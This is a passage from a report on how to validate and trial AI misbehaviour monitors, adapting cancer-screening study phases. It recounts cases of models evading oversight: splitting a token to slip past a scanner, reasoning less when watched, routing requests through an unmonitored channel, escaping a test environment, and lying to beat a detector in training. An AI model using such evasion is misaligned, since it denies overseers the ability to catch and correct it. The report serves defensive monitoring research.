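Two other studies have more independent labels but less representative episodes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) requires labels from people or fixed rules rather than another language model. One of its test sets has 62 misaligned runs and 326 controls, but all the controls succeeded at their task, so it lacks the honest failures that make Kezendirane's test hard. Al Zami and colleagues tested their finished lie detector on Aletheia's Quest, using other teams' labels. The detector would have ranked 16th of 30, a disappointing but believable result for a blind test. The lies came from fine-tuned models and models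 instructed to lie.

Large collections of real agent sessions exist. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a growing collection from hundreds of users, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions. In that analysis, GPT-5.4 labelled 16,118 records of misalignment, and two researchers independently labelled a random 100 of them to check its labels. This is a reasonable way to study why agents frustrate their users, but 100 records are too few to find rare deception.

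| Study | Episodes from the intended use | Labels independent of the detector | Detector fixed and scored blind | Enough cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kezendirane | No, a simulated task | Yes, by replay | Mostly, though Gemini's test reused old episodes | No, 14 and then 4 |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, for ordinary chat | No, model graders | Forecasts frozen, no separate detector | Yes, for common categories |
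| *Safeguarding LLM Agents* | No, benchmark tasks | Yes, by rules and people | Unclear | Yes, 62 in one set and 148 in another |
| Al Zami and colleagues | No, induced lies | Yes, from other teams | Yes | Varies by dataset |

OpenAI could probably turn its cohort into a PRoBE study for at least one behaviour, deceiving the user about tool use. Williams and colleagues track this kind of misaligned action, and a reviewer can check what a model says about its tool use against the tool log. A program could extract every reply that mentions a tool. People who hadn't seen any grader's output could then read the replies that seem to disagree with the log, plus a random sample of the others. This would give OpenAI real cases with labels that don't depend on its graders, and it could score a locked monitor on them.

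## Running a detector on live traffic

A PRoBE study scores stored, completed episodes, so the scores can't affect what the agent does. In phase 4, the detector scores traffic as it arrives. A developer can begin with *silent running*, in which the system records every alarm but nobody interrupts an agent because of one. In *live use*, an alarm leads to action, such as pausing the agent or calling the security team.

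Silent running lets flagged episodes play out, so reviewers can see whether the agent went on to misbehave and how much warning the detector gave. In live use, if the system pauses an agent that is planning to copy customer data, reviewers have to decide whether the plan alone counts as a case. Without a rule for this, the number of confirmed cases could fall just because the detector is stopping agents before they act.

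Going live may also change how the monitored model behaves. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it write much less reasoning, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the chain of thought. A model in live use might learn that it is being monitored if its session resumes after a pause and the conversation mentions the alarm. The detector could then be less accurate than it was in silent running.

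Pepe and colleagues suggest starting phase 4 where a useful test is most likely to succeed, even if the results then apply less widely. They reason that a failure there will probably end the research, while a success will lead to more. For an AI developer, the best place to start is probably its own staff's use of agents, because it can keep full transcripts and ask the employee what the agent was supposed to do.

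### The rates that alarms can show

Suppose a detector scores a million episodes and flags 10,000, and reviewers confirm 50 of those as cases. The detection rate $D$, the share of all episodes that are both flagged and confirmed, is 50 per million, with a 95% interval of about 37 to 66. The false-referral rate $F$ is 9,950 per million, or just under 1%. Almost all episodes are controls, so $F$ is a good estimate of the FPR.

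The TPR is much harder to estimate. If reviewers read only flagged episodes, the detector has caught every case they know about, so its TPR appears to be 100%. This is the most extreme form of verification bias. Because $D$ is the prevalence multiplied by the TPR, the 50 confirmed cases could come from 100 actual cases and a TPR of 50%, or from 1,000 actual cases and a TPR of 5%.

To narrow this down, reviewers can read a random sample of the 990,000 unflagged episodes. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no cases. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for false alarms, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of unflagged episodes are cases. That is up to 990 missed cases, so the detector may have caught only 50 of 1,040, a TPR of about 5%. The table shows how slowly this lower bound rises if reviewers keep reading and still find no cases, assuming each episode takes ten minutes to read.

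| Unflagged episodes read, with no case found | Reading time | Cases the detector may have missed | Lowest plausible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 500 hours | 990 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 5,000 hours | 99 | 34% |
| 100,000 | 16,700 hours | 30 | 63% |

These limits also assume that the reviewers recognise every case they read.

Reports from outside the monitoring system can set an upper limit on the TPR. Pepe and colleagues recommend tracking cancers that screening missed but symptoms later revealed. The AI equivalents are user complaints, security incidents and faults found weeks later in an agent's code. If these reveal 20 cases that the detector didn't flag, it has caught at most 50 of 70, or 71%. Together with the 3,000 unflagged episodes, this gives a range of 5% to 71%, which is wide but more informative than the apparent 100%. The true TPR could be well below the upper limit, since some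 deceptions will never be reported.

Some alarms will remain unresolved. Pepe and colleagues want researchers to record how many people with a positive test attend the follow-up examination. An AI developer may be unable to settle an alarm because a customer's privacy terms prevent it from keeping the transcript. Suppose reviewers settle 9,000 of the 10,000 alarms, confirming 45 of them, and can't resolve the other 1,000. The detection rate could then be anywhere from 45 to 1,045 per million. The developer should report unresolved alarms separately, because counting them all as false could make misbehaviour look rarer than it is.

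### Comparing two detectors on the same traffic

A developer can find out which of two detectors catches more cases without knowing the TPR of either. If detectors A and B score the same episodes, the prevalence $\pi$ is the same for both and cancels out:

$$\frac{D_B}{D_A} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}_B}{\pi \times \text{TPR}_A} = \frac{\text{TPR}_B}{\text{TPR}_A}$$

Suppose each detector flags 10,000 of the million episodes, and reviewers confirm 50 of A's alarms and 75 of B's, including 40 cases that both detectors flagged. B's TPR is 1.5 times A's, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 1.9. The ratio of their false-referral rates gives the ratio of their FPRs, which is almost exactly 1. B is therefore the better detector at these thresholds, whether the TPRs are 5% and 7.5% or 50% and 75%.

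The two detectors have found 85 different cases between them, so A's TPR is at most 50/85, or 59%. If the detectors' errors were independent, B's cases would be a fair sample of all cases, and A's TPR would be about 40/75, or 53%. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many of the animals in a second catch were also in the first. For detectors, this estimate of TPR is likely to be too high, because blatant cases are easy for both to catch and subtle ones are hard for both.

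For a fair comparison, reviewers must judge every alarm by the same standard, without knowing which detector raised it. Both detectors should also log alarms without intervening. If only detector A can pause agents, it will end some episodes before detector B would have flagged them.

Pepe and colleagues distinguish studies that test whether one screening method is better than another from studies that test whether two methods perform similarly enough to count as equivalent. A developer who wants to replace a language-model monitor with a cheaper probe needs to run an equivalence study and to set the largest acceptable loss in detection rate beforehand. A study too small to detect a difference would not show that the two are equally good.

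The calculation doesn't work when one detector monitors two models, since the prevalence and the TPR may both differ between them. In the system card, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Each model wrote a new final turn for each task, while another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

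Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but it could mean that Astra misbehaves less, that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour, or both. If the monitor caught 60% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 28% of Astra's, the two models would be misbehaving equally often.

The fall in flags may partly reflect weaker detection. OpenAI's monitor reads the reasoning, actions and tool outputs together, and the system card reports that monitors with this access generally detected less about Astra than about Sol. However, monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, and OpenAI thinks many highly destructive actions would be obvious without any reasoning. The fall in flags is therefore better evidence about destructive actions than about deception.

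On 9.6% of the tasks, Astra also wrote that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model wrote this, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. Suspicions that the models did not write down could have affected this result, and the flags are not confirmed cases.

### What OpenAI and Google have reported

The closest published figure to an alarm rate from real use comes from SecurityBrief, which reported about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs of OpenAI's internal coding agents. Some of those alerts were staff tests, which a developer should exclude from both $D$ and $F$. But nobody can calculate either rate without the number of tests and the number of confirmed cases.

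OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. In one episode, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks the session as a whole instead of each action alone.

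To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it ran. Someone who judged severity by what the command could have done might have rated it higher. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so the replay didn't reproduce all the original cases.

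OpenAI had detected no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but the monitor may have missed some cases.

OpenAI widened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. Before then, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had concentrated on internal deployments and training runs of its most capable models, and had not monitored all the training and other work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and of every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

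When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it extended a similar system to customers who use the model through Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, its main interface for developers' own software. The system doesn't cover Chat Completions, an older interface where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some Responses API requests have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check each of these requests and alert the customer, but it can't link them as one episode or pause the conversation automatically. An agent that split a forbidden action across several such requests, as the long-running model split its token, might therefore be harder to detect.

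These three OpenAI documents describe coverage and procedures in some detail, but they don't give the number of live alarms, confirmed cases or false alarms, or the results of reading a random sample of unflagged episodes. This omission is understandable for external use of Astra, because the system card was first published on launch day. OpenAI should have had such figures for its internal monitors by then.

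Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their research informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The error rates described earlier come from test sets the researchers assembled. One set was random traffic with very long prompts, and they counted every flag on it as a false alarm. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of these prompts, which is a useful guide to how many long prompts it would flag in use, provided the live system has a similar threshold. The tests can't provide a detection rate, because the researchers chose how many attacks to include.

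Alarms from these probes are also hard to confirm. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble common requests from people who defend computer systems. A reviewer who sees only the prompt may be unable to tell whether an attacker or a defender wrote it.

### Reviewer workload

If the million episodes in the example arrive over 30 days, reviewers receive about 333 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, that is 56 hours of reading, or full-time work for seven people. With just one fewer reviewer, the team could read only 288 alarms a day. After a month, about 1,350 alarms would be waiting, and a new one would take nearly five days to reach a reviewer, however quickly the detector raised it.

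Sorting flags by severity lets reviewers reach the worst cases sooner. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received flags at level 3 or above on 0.063% of tasks and at level 1 or 2 on 13.62%. If real traffic produced the same rates, a million tasks would generate about 630 serious flags, which reviewers could read in 105 hours. The 136,200 less serious flags would take about 22,700 hours, so reviewers could read only a small sample.

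Reviewers should still read that sample, because the system can detect a serious case and underrate it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage its infrastructure in a test environment and hide it, Astra sometimes avoided a top-priority flag, the only kind that pages the security team. In one example, Astra sent requests to a model through an unmonitored route, described this as a narrow test alongside genuine work, and got past a monitor that could see everything it did. Such mistakes are probably more common among low-priority flags than in unflagged traffic, so reviewers should find more of them per hour by reading those flags.

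Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 9,950 false alarms, they will add about 100 false cases to the 50 real ones and triple the apparent detection rate. A second reviewer should therefore check every confirmed case, which takes little time because there are so few.

Some systems let the user decide whether to continue after an alarm. OpenAI's monitor for the long-running model pauses a session, and the user can resume it if the alarm seems false. Users can do the same in some products that run Astra. This spreads the work of reviewing alarms among users and draws on what they know about the task, but their decisions aren't reliable labels. A user in a hurry may resume a session in which the agent exceeded its permissions, and another may abandon a harmless one. A developer that wants to estimate $F$ should have independent reviewers check a random sample of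 these decisions.

### The delay between alarm and action

Under OpenAI's rules for its internal systems, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitoring system first surfaces concerning activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Because the teams pause whenever they are unsure, there will be more pauses than confirmed cases.

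An hour's delay in detection can be too long. The long-running model took about an hour to find a flaw in its test environment and then used the flaw to post a result on a public GitHub page, although it had been told to post only on Slack. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. Little harm came of this because the result was an improvement in training a small language model, but if the post had contained passwords, closing it would have been too late to keep them secret.

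The external monitor for Astra also runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each action, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. A detector can avoid this by checking an action before it takes effect, as the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent does. Similarly, in certain high-risk uses of Astra, the system stops sending text to the user when a probe suggests that the model may be about to write something harmful, and waits for a separate check to finish. Checking first makes the user wait, and a check on a single action or passage may miss a plan that becomes clear only over many steps.

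Developers should therefore record when each alarm came, as well as whether it was correct. If 30 of the 50 confirmed cases were flagged only after the harmful act, the detector could have prevented harm in at most 20 cases per million, not 50. Reviewers should measure this from the moment somebody could have stopped the agent, because an alarm raised five minutes before the act is of no use if it waits in a queue for an hour.

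### Serious alarms during silent running

Pepe and colleagues note that ethics matters more in phase 4 than in earlier phases, because the results now affect people. During silent running, nobody acts on the results, so if an alarm is correct and the developer lets the agent continue, a user or an outside company may suffer harm that the developer could have prevented. Most of the people affected never agreed to take part in a study.

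The best argument for running a new detector silently is that nobody yet knows whether its alarms are accurate. A detector that interrupts 10,000 episodes to stop 50 dangerous ones may do more harm than good, and the developer needs a trial to find out. This argument holds only if existing safeguards stay on throughout, and it weakens as reviewers confirm more alarms. It also doesn't justify leaving the alarms unread until the study ends. Even when a detector isn't running silently, staff can fail to act on a correct alarm, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, when they saw an alert and let the run continue.

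A developer can deal with most of this by setting an exception before the study begins. The 100 highest-scoring episodes in every million could, for instance, go straight to an on-call team that can stop the agent, while the other 9,900 alarms stay silent. At ten minutes each, the team would need about 17 hours to read those 100 episodes. The study plan should state how to classify an episode that the team stops early, for example by whether the agent had already taken a forbidden action or had clearly begun to prepare one.

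The exception makes the silent results slightly less complete, because nobody will know how the stopped episodes would have ended, but letting a serious attack continue for the sake of the data would be much worse. Alarms just below the cut-off are harder to handle, because they may include real harm that nobody looks at for days. If reviewers read a random sample of these alarms promptly, they would learn whether the cut-off is too high, and the developer could lower it before the study ends.

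## Testing whether acting on alarms reduces harm

A developer that runs a detector on live traffic learns how many alarms are real, but not how much harm its staff prevent by acting on them. In Phase 5, researchers measure this by comparing the harm in work where staff act on the detector's alarms with the harm in similar work that has only the usual safeguards.

### How an accurate detector can fail to help

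An alarm prevents harm only if it comes in time, someone acts on it and the action works. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the episodes that would end in harm. Half of those flags come before the harm, staff act on 80% of the early ones, and the action succeeds 90% of the time. The share of harm prevented is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.22$$

Raising the TPR to 90% would increase this only to 32%. Holding back each action until the detector has checked it, so that every flag came in time, would increase it to 43% even if the detector were no more accurate.

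Before the Hugging Face attack, staff failed to act on one correct alert, and their response to another didn't stop the agents. A response can also backfire, as OpenAI's penalties for "bad thoughts" did.

Responding to alarms can cause harm, in addition to the time spent on false alarms. For example, pausing an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. If the detector mostly catches minor misbehaviour, responses could do more harm than they prevent.

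Overdiagnosis occurs when an alarm is correct but the behaviour would never have done any harm. An agent might open a forbidden file and ignore its contents, or plan to use a password that no longer works. Reviewers would rightly confirm both as violations, so neither is a false alarm. Suppose a trial has two equal groups, and staff stop 120 confirmed violations in the monitored one. That group has 10 harmful incidents and the other has 20. Monitoring seems to have prevented about 10 incidents, so roughly 110 of the 120 violations would have caused no harm.

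A developer can estimate how much harm a stop prevented by restoring the stopped agent in a sealed copy of its environment and letting it continue 20 times. If the agent does harm in 2 of the 20 runs, the stop prevented about 0.1 incidents on average. That estimate will be too low if the agent recognises the copy and behaves better in it.

### What three cancer screening trials found

The US National Lung Screening Trial is the clearest success of the three. According to *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening*, it randomised over 53,000 heavy smokers and former smokers, aged 55 to 74, to three annual rounds of either low-dose CT scans or chest X-rays. After a median of 6.5 years, 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group had died of lung cancer, a 20% reduction in the death rate. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* puts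 this at one death prevented for every 320 people screened. Deaths from all causes were 6.7% lower in the CT group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after 12.3 years.

The CT group also had 1,060 lung cancers, compared with 941 in the X-ray group. Some of the extra 119 would probably have appeared later in the X-ray group, and others might never have caused symptoms. To limit overdiagnosis, doctors in the trial biopsied small nodules only once they had grown. Ordinary practice may be less careful. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* studied Asian women after CT screening became available to them. Early-stage diagnoses rose more than sixfold but late-stage disease did not fall, so the paper attributes virtually all of the increase to overdiagnosis. A monitoring team could copy the trial's rule by watching a mildly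 suspicious run for a few more steps before stopping it, though this would delay the team's response.

Screening in the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) found cancers earlier without saving a detectable number of lives. The trial randomised about 202,000 women past the menopause to annual CA-125 blood tests, annual ultrasound or no screening. *The Lancet* published the mortality results in 2021, after a median follow-up of 16 years. Compared with no screening, the blood-test group had 47% more cancers diagnosed at stage I, the earliest, and about 25% fewer at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. But about 0.6% of the women in every group had died of the disease. Perhaps treatment could do little about the tumours that the test found earlier, whichever stage they were found at.

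NHS-Galleri, the newest of the three, evaluated a blood test for many cancers at once. Its researchers took blood three times, a year apart, from about 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77. The laboratory tested samples from half of them and stored the rest. The researchers hoped for 20% fewer diagnoses at stage III or IV across 12 types of cancer (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*). The trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

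The test did fairly well as a detector. It flagged about a third of people with cancer and fewer than 0.5% of people without it, and about half of the positive results were real, according to Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*. Screening found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the other, as The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports. But there was no fall in stage III and IV diagnoses taken together, so the trial missed its main goal. GRAIL (2026), the company that makes the test, gives these differences between the tested group and the other group:

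| Screening round | Stage III or IV | Stage IV only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19% more | 9% fewer |
| Second | 5% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Third | 12% fewer | 26% fewer |
| All three | 3% more (95% interval: 8% fewer to 14% more) | 14% fewer (26% fewer to 0.2% fewer) |

GRAIL argues that some cancers moved from stage IV to stage III, and that the first round found cancers that doctors have yet to find in the untested group. It regards the later rounds as the better guide to a permanent programme. That may be right, but the later rounds look better partly because cancers found in the first round can't be counted again. The fall in stage IV cancers was a secondary result in a trial that missed its main goal, and UKCTOCS had a similar fall but no reduction in deaths. The tested group also had 237 more cancers, and nobody yet knows how many of those would have caused harm.

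Experts disagree about what the results show. Levin-Scherz quotes an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that gives an "unambiguous 'no'" to population-wide screening. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that the next day, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted six to four that the test is effective, and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. NDTV's *New Blood Test Claims To Detect Over 50 Cancers Before Symptoms* reports that the advisers also wanted the word "early" removed from the label.

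### Designing a trial for an agent monitor

A company whose engineering teams use coding agents could run a similar trial. It would choose teams at random to receive the new monitor, along with an on-call group that responds to its alarms. The other teams would keep their usual safeguards. Their transcripts would be stored unscored, like the untested blood in NHS-Galleri, so nobody would knowingly ignore an alarm. After the trial, the researchers could score those transcripts to see which incidents the monitor would have flagged. If the two sets of teams differed mainly in incidents that the monitor did not flag, the cause would probably be luck, or people and agents behaving differently because they knew about the monitor.

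Randomising single runs would provide more units than randomising teams, but the effects of an alarm would spill over into other runs. An engineer who receives an alarm about one run will probably change the instructions for the next, whichever group it is in. Agents may also share files or messages. The groups would become more alike, so the trial would understate the benefit of acting on alarms. Randomising recurring workloads, such as nightly software updates, reduces this problem. Randomising whole teams reduces it further, as long as their agents run on separate servers and the developer doesn't retrain the shared model on the alarms during the trial.

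Spill-over can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Mann and colleagues found modest delays in cancer diagnosis in the regions that took part in NHS-Galleri, and epocrates, a medical news service, links these to the extra investigations that screening generated. In an AI trial, if the same security staff serve both groups, alarms from the monitored teams could delay help for the unmonitored teams, and more of their incidents would then become serious. The on-call group should therefore be extra staff.

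The main endpoint could be the number of confirmed incidents above a set severity, such as lost data, leaked passwords or unauthorised changes to another team's system. The researchers have to search for incidents equally hard in both groups, using access logs, user reports and a random audit of runs. If they relied on the monitor, the monitored teams would seem to have more incidents, just as the tested group in NHS-Galleri had more cancers. They should also date each incident by when it happened, because a new monitor will reveal old ones in its first weeks. Reviewers should judge severity without knowing which group an incident came from.

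A second endpoint should count serious losses from any cause, including outages that follow a mistaken pause. This is like counting all deaths in a screening trial, and would show whether the monitor replaces one kind of harm with another. The company would also want to know how much work each group finished and how many hours the responders spent. It should analyse every team in its assigned group, even if the team switched the monitor off, because some teams would also do that in normal use.

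### How many incidents a trial needs

The size of a trial depends mainly on the number of incidents, not the number of runs. Let $R$ be the incident rate with monitoring divided by the rate without it. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a two-sided 5% significance level, the total number of incidents needed is about

$$d = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln R)^2}$$

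For a 20% reduction, $R$ is 0.8 and $d$ is about 630, close to the 650 deaths that Pepe and colleagues calculated. For a 50% reduction, $d$ is only about 66. The last column assumes one incident in every 10,000 unmonitored episodes.

| Reduction in incidents | Incidents needed | Expected without and with monitoring | Episodes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 350 and 280 | 7 million |
| 30% | 247 | 145 and 102 | 2.9 million |
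| 50% | 66 | 44 and 22 | 880,000 |

A trial of the detector that prevented 22% of harm in the earlier example would need about 530 incidents, so a developer should probably speed up a slow response before running one.

Randomising teams raises these numbers because some teams do riskier work than others. Suppose unmonitored teams average two incidents each during the trial, monitoring halves that, and the underlying rates vary between teams with a standard deviation of half the mean. The trial would then need about 35 teams in each group and 105 incidents in total, instead of 66.

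A trial would need fewer episodes if the developer monitored every episode and randomised only the flagged ones to receive a response or none. If the monitor flags half of all incidents and the response prevents half of those, the overall reduction is 25%, and an ordinary trial would need about 4.3 million episodes. Among flagged episodes the reduction is 50%, so about 1.8 million would be enough. But staff would have to leave some alarms unanswered, which is defensible only for minor misbehaviour. This design also would not measure any change in behaviour caused by monitoring itself.

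### Near misses in place of catastrophes

No trial can use catastrophes as its endpoint. If one occurred in every 100 million unmonitored episodes, a trial would need 8.8 billion episodes, including 66 catastrophes, to detect that monitoring had halved the rate. A trial with no catastrophes in either group would provide almost no evidence about whether monitoring prevents them. Researchers have to count near misses instead, such as cases where an agent gains administrator rights it should not have but does no damage.

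A near miss is a *surrogate endpoint*, a substitute for the outcome that matters. NHS-Galleri used late-stage cancer as its surrogate, and The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* describes an analysis of how well that surrogate predicted cancer deaths in 41 earlier screening trials. Screening significantly reduced late-stage cancer in 13 of the trials, but 62% of those 13 showed no effect on cancer deaths. Of the trials that did reduce deaths, 44% had found no reduction in late-stage cancer. Some of these mismatches may have occurred only because a trial was too small to show an effect on one of the two measures. The two measures agreed strongly for lung cancer but poorly for colorectal and prostate cancer, so the reliability of a surrogate may depend on the disease.

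Using near misses as a surrogate for AI catastrophes assumes that both have the same causes and that monitoring prevents both about equally well. Suppose 95% of near misses come from careless agents and 5% from agents deliberately hiding what they do. If monitoring prevents 60% of the careless near misses and 5% of the deliberate ones, near misses fall by 57%. If catastrophes come only from deliberate deception, they fall by 5%. Researchers should therefore report near misses separately by cause, as far as they can tell the causes apart. They could also check across several trials whether incidents of real but limited damage fall when near misses do. That would support using near misses as a surrogate for moderate harm, but extending the result to catastrophes would still be an assumption.

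### When a trial would be too slow

GRAIL argued in 2024 that a trial measuring deaths would take a decade or more, that the test would be obsolete by then, and that patients should not have to wait. AI developers can make the same argument more strongly because they replace models within months.

For common incidents, though, an AI trial could be quick. OpenAI's internal coding agents have averaged at least four million runs a month. At that rate, the 880,000-episode trial would take about a week if incidents occurred once in 10,000 runs. If they occurred once in 100,000, a trial would take a little over two months. Randomising teams and waiting for incidents to surface would lengthen these times. Smaller companies would have to pool their results.

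According to The Cancer Letter, the US National Cancer Institute would keep a trial from becoming outdated as tests improve by comparing several tests with one control group, so that new tests can be added when they are ready. The institute would also keep the raw measurements and the blood so that researchers could apply improved software to old samples. An AI developer could likewise add a trial group for each new monitor and use the monitor to rescore stored transcripts. Rescoring would show which incidents the new monitor would have flagged, but not whether anyone would have stopped them in time.

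A staggered roll-out eventually extends monitoring to every team. With 80 teams, the company could switch on monitoring for 20 randomly chosen teams each month. In each of the first three months, researchers would compare the monitored teams with those still waiting. If the company updates its model in the second month, the update affects both groups, so researchers won't mistake its effects for those of monitoring.

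A simple before-and-after comparison lacks this protection. For example, the new monitor may not explain the lack of serious circumvention after OpenAI restored access to its long-running model. Staff knew about the earlier episodes and may have used the model more carefully.

When researchers can't randomise, they can compare changes across sites. Suppose incidents per 100,000 runs fall from 12 to 6 at a company that adopts a monitor and from 10 to 8 at one that does not. If the first company's rate would otherwise have fallen by a fifth, as the second's did, it would have reached 9.6, so monitoring reduced it by about 38%. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because a company that adopts a monitor may also be tightening its permissions.

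Modelling, the "phase 4.5" that Pepe and colleagues suggested, is the cheapest option. The NHS-Galleri trial gives one test of its accuracy. Before the trial's results came out, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* used English cancer records to predict that late-stage cancer would fall by 6% to 23%. The trial's best estimate was a rise of 3%, and its confidence interval ruled out all but the bottom of the predicted range. Anyone modelling an AI monitor would have to guess how fast staff respond and how often they succeed, because developers have published few figures on either. Modelling could still show that a trial isn't worth running, for instance if even optimistic guesses put the harm prevented below 5%.

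## Revalidating a detector when the monitored model changes

A trial of whether monitoring reduces harm may last longer than the monitored model stays in use. This is probably the strongest objection to borrowing the phases from cancer research. The biology of ovarian cancer was much the same at the end of UKCTOCS as at the start, and measuring CA-125 did not change the tumours. AI developers replace models within months and train them further in between, sometimes using a detector's alarms. They also test models in settings that the models may recognise as tests. Each of these problems can invalidate a TPR measured earlier, but they need different remedies.

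### Replacing the model

A probe's weights fit one model's activations. If a new model's activation vectors have a different length, the old weights can't be used. If the length is the same, the old probe will run, but its scores may be meaningless because separately trained models may store information in different directions. The developer has to run labelled examples through the new model, choose a layer, fit new weights and set a new threshold. This produces a new detector, so the old true and false positive rates don't apply to it.

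Much of the expensive work carries over to a new model. The developer can reuse contextual falsehoods to train every new probe, because their labels are the same whichever model reads the transcript. The labelling rules, study plan and accuracy targets usually carry over too. Introspective labels don't, because they depend on what a particular model believed.

A black-box monitor needs no refitting, because it reads text, but its accuracy depends on how the new model writes and misbehaves. The developer can't tell from the number of alarms whether the monitor still works. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a monitor with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1% raises about 10,050 alarms per million episodes, and it would raise about 10,000 if its TPR fell to zero.

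The FPR is quick to measure again. OpenAI's internal coding agents would take less than two hours to produce the 9,500 random episodes needed to set a 1% threshold. The TPR takes longer because it requires cases of the behaviour being detected. A company with 100,000 episodes a month would need about five months to collect 50 cases at that prevalence, and might have replaced the model again by then.

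Developers often upgrade the monitor along with the model. Exame reports AISI's concern that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, so a monitor from the new model's family could miss that model's mistakes. Upgrading them one at a time would at least show which change affected the results.

### Testing a changed detector on old specimens

PRoBE also accounts for changes to the test. A pivotal study might use a laboratory version because the commercial version doesn't exist yet. PRoBE recommends evaluating the commercial version separately, preferably on the specimens from the pivotal study.

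Testing both detectors on the same stored cases works well for AI when only the detector has changed. Suppose the old monitor caught 35 of 50 stored cases, and a cheaper one catches 33 of those 35 plus 3 that the old one missed. The new monitor's TPR is 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from about 7 points lower to 11 points higher. If the developer had tested each monitor on a different 50 cases and found the same two TPRs, the interval would have run from about 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

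OpenAI did something similar when it replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test, like its earlier ones on the incident, with the benefit of hindsight. A live alarm in September is better evidence, although it is only one case. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

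Examples of deceptive or dangerous behaviour from an earlier model are much less useful once the monitored model has changed. A monitor's score on last year's transcripts shows how well it detects such behaviour in last year's model. Testing a new probe on those transcripts has a similar limit, because the new model would be processing another model's lies rather than generating its own. The old examples can still reveal a broken detector, since one that fails on familiar cases probably isn't ready for new ones. To estimate the true positive rate (TPR), the developer needs cases that the new model produced.

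### Training against the detector

Developers have a financial reason to use detectors in training. Inexpensive labellers may reward a lie because they don't notice it, and a detector can pass suspicious answers to someone who will check them properly. But a model trained this way can still earn the highest reward by telling lies that the detector misses.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 examples to find out whether such training produces honesty or evasion. Each example contains some facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer is "no" when the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

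They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and simulated the labellers' choices on the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the probe missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. If $R_t$ and $R_d$ are the values of the truthful and deceptive answers, the chance that the labeller preferred the truth was

$$P = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

The labeller therefore preferred the lie 73% of the time if the probe missed it and 12% of the time if the probe caught it.

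Cundy and Gleave trained small Llama models on these choices using either GRPO or DPO. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the reward each one receives, so it can discover which lies succeed. With DPO, it learns only from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.
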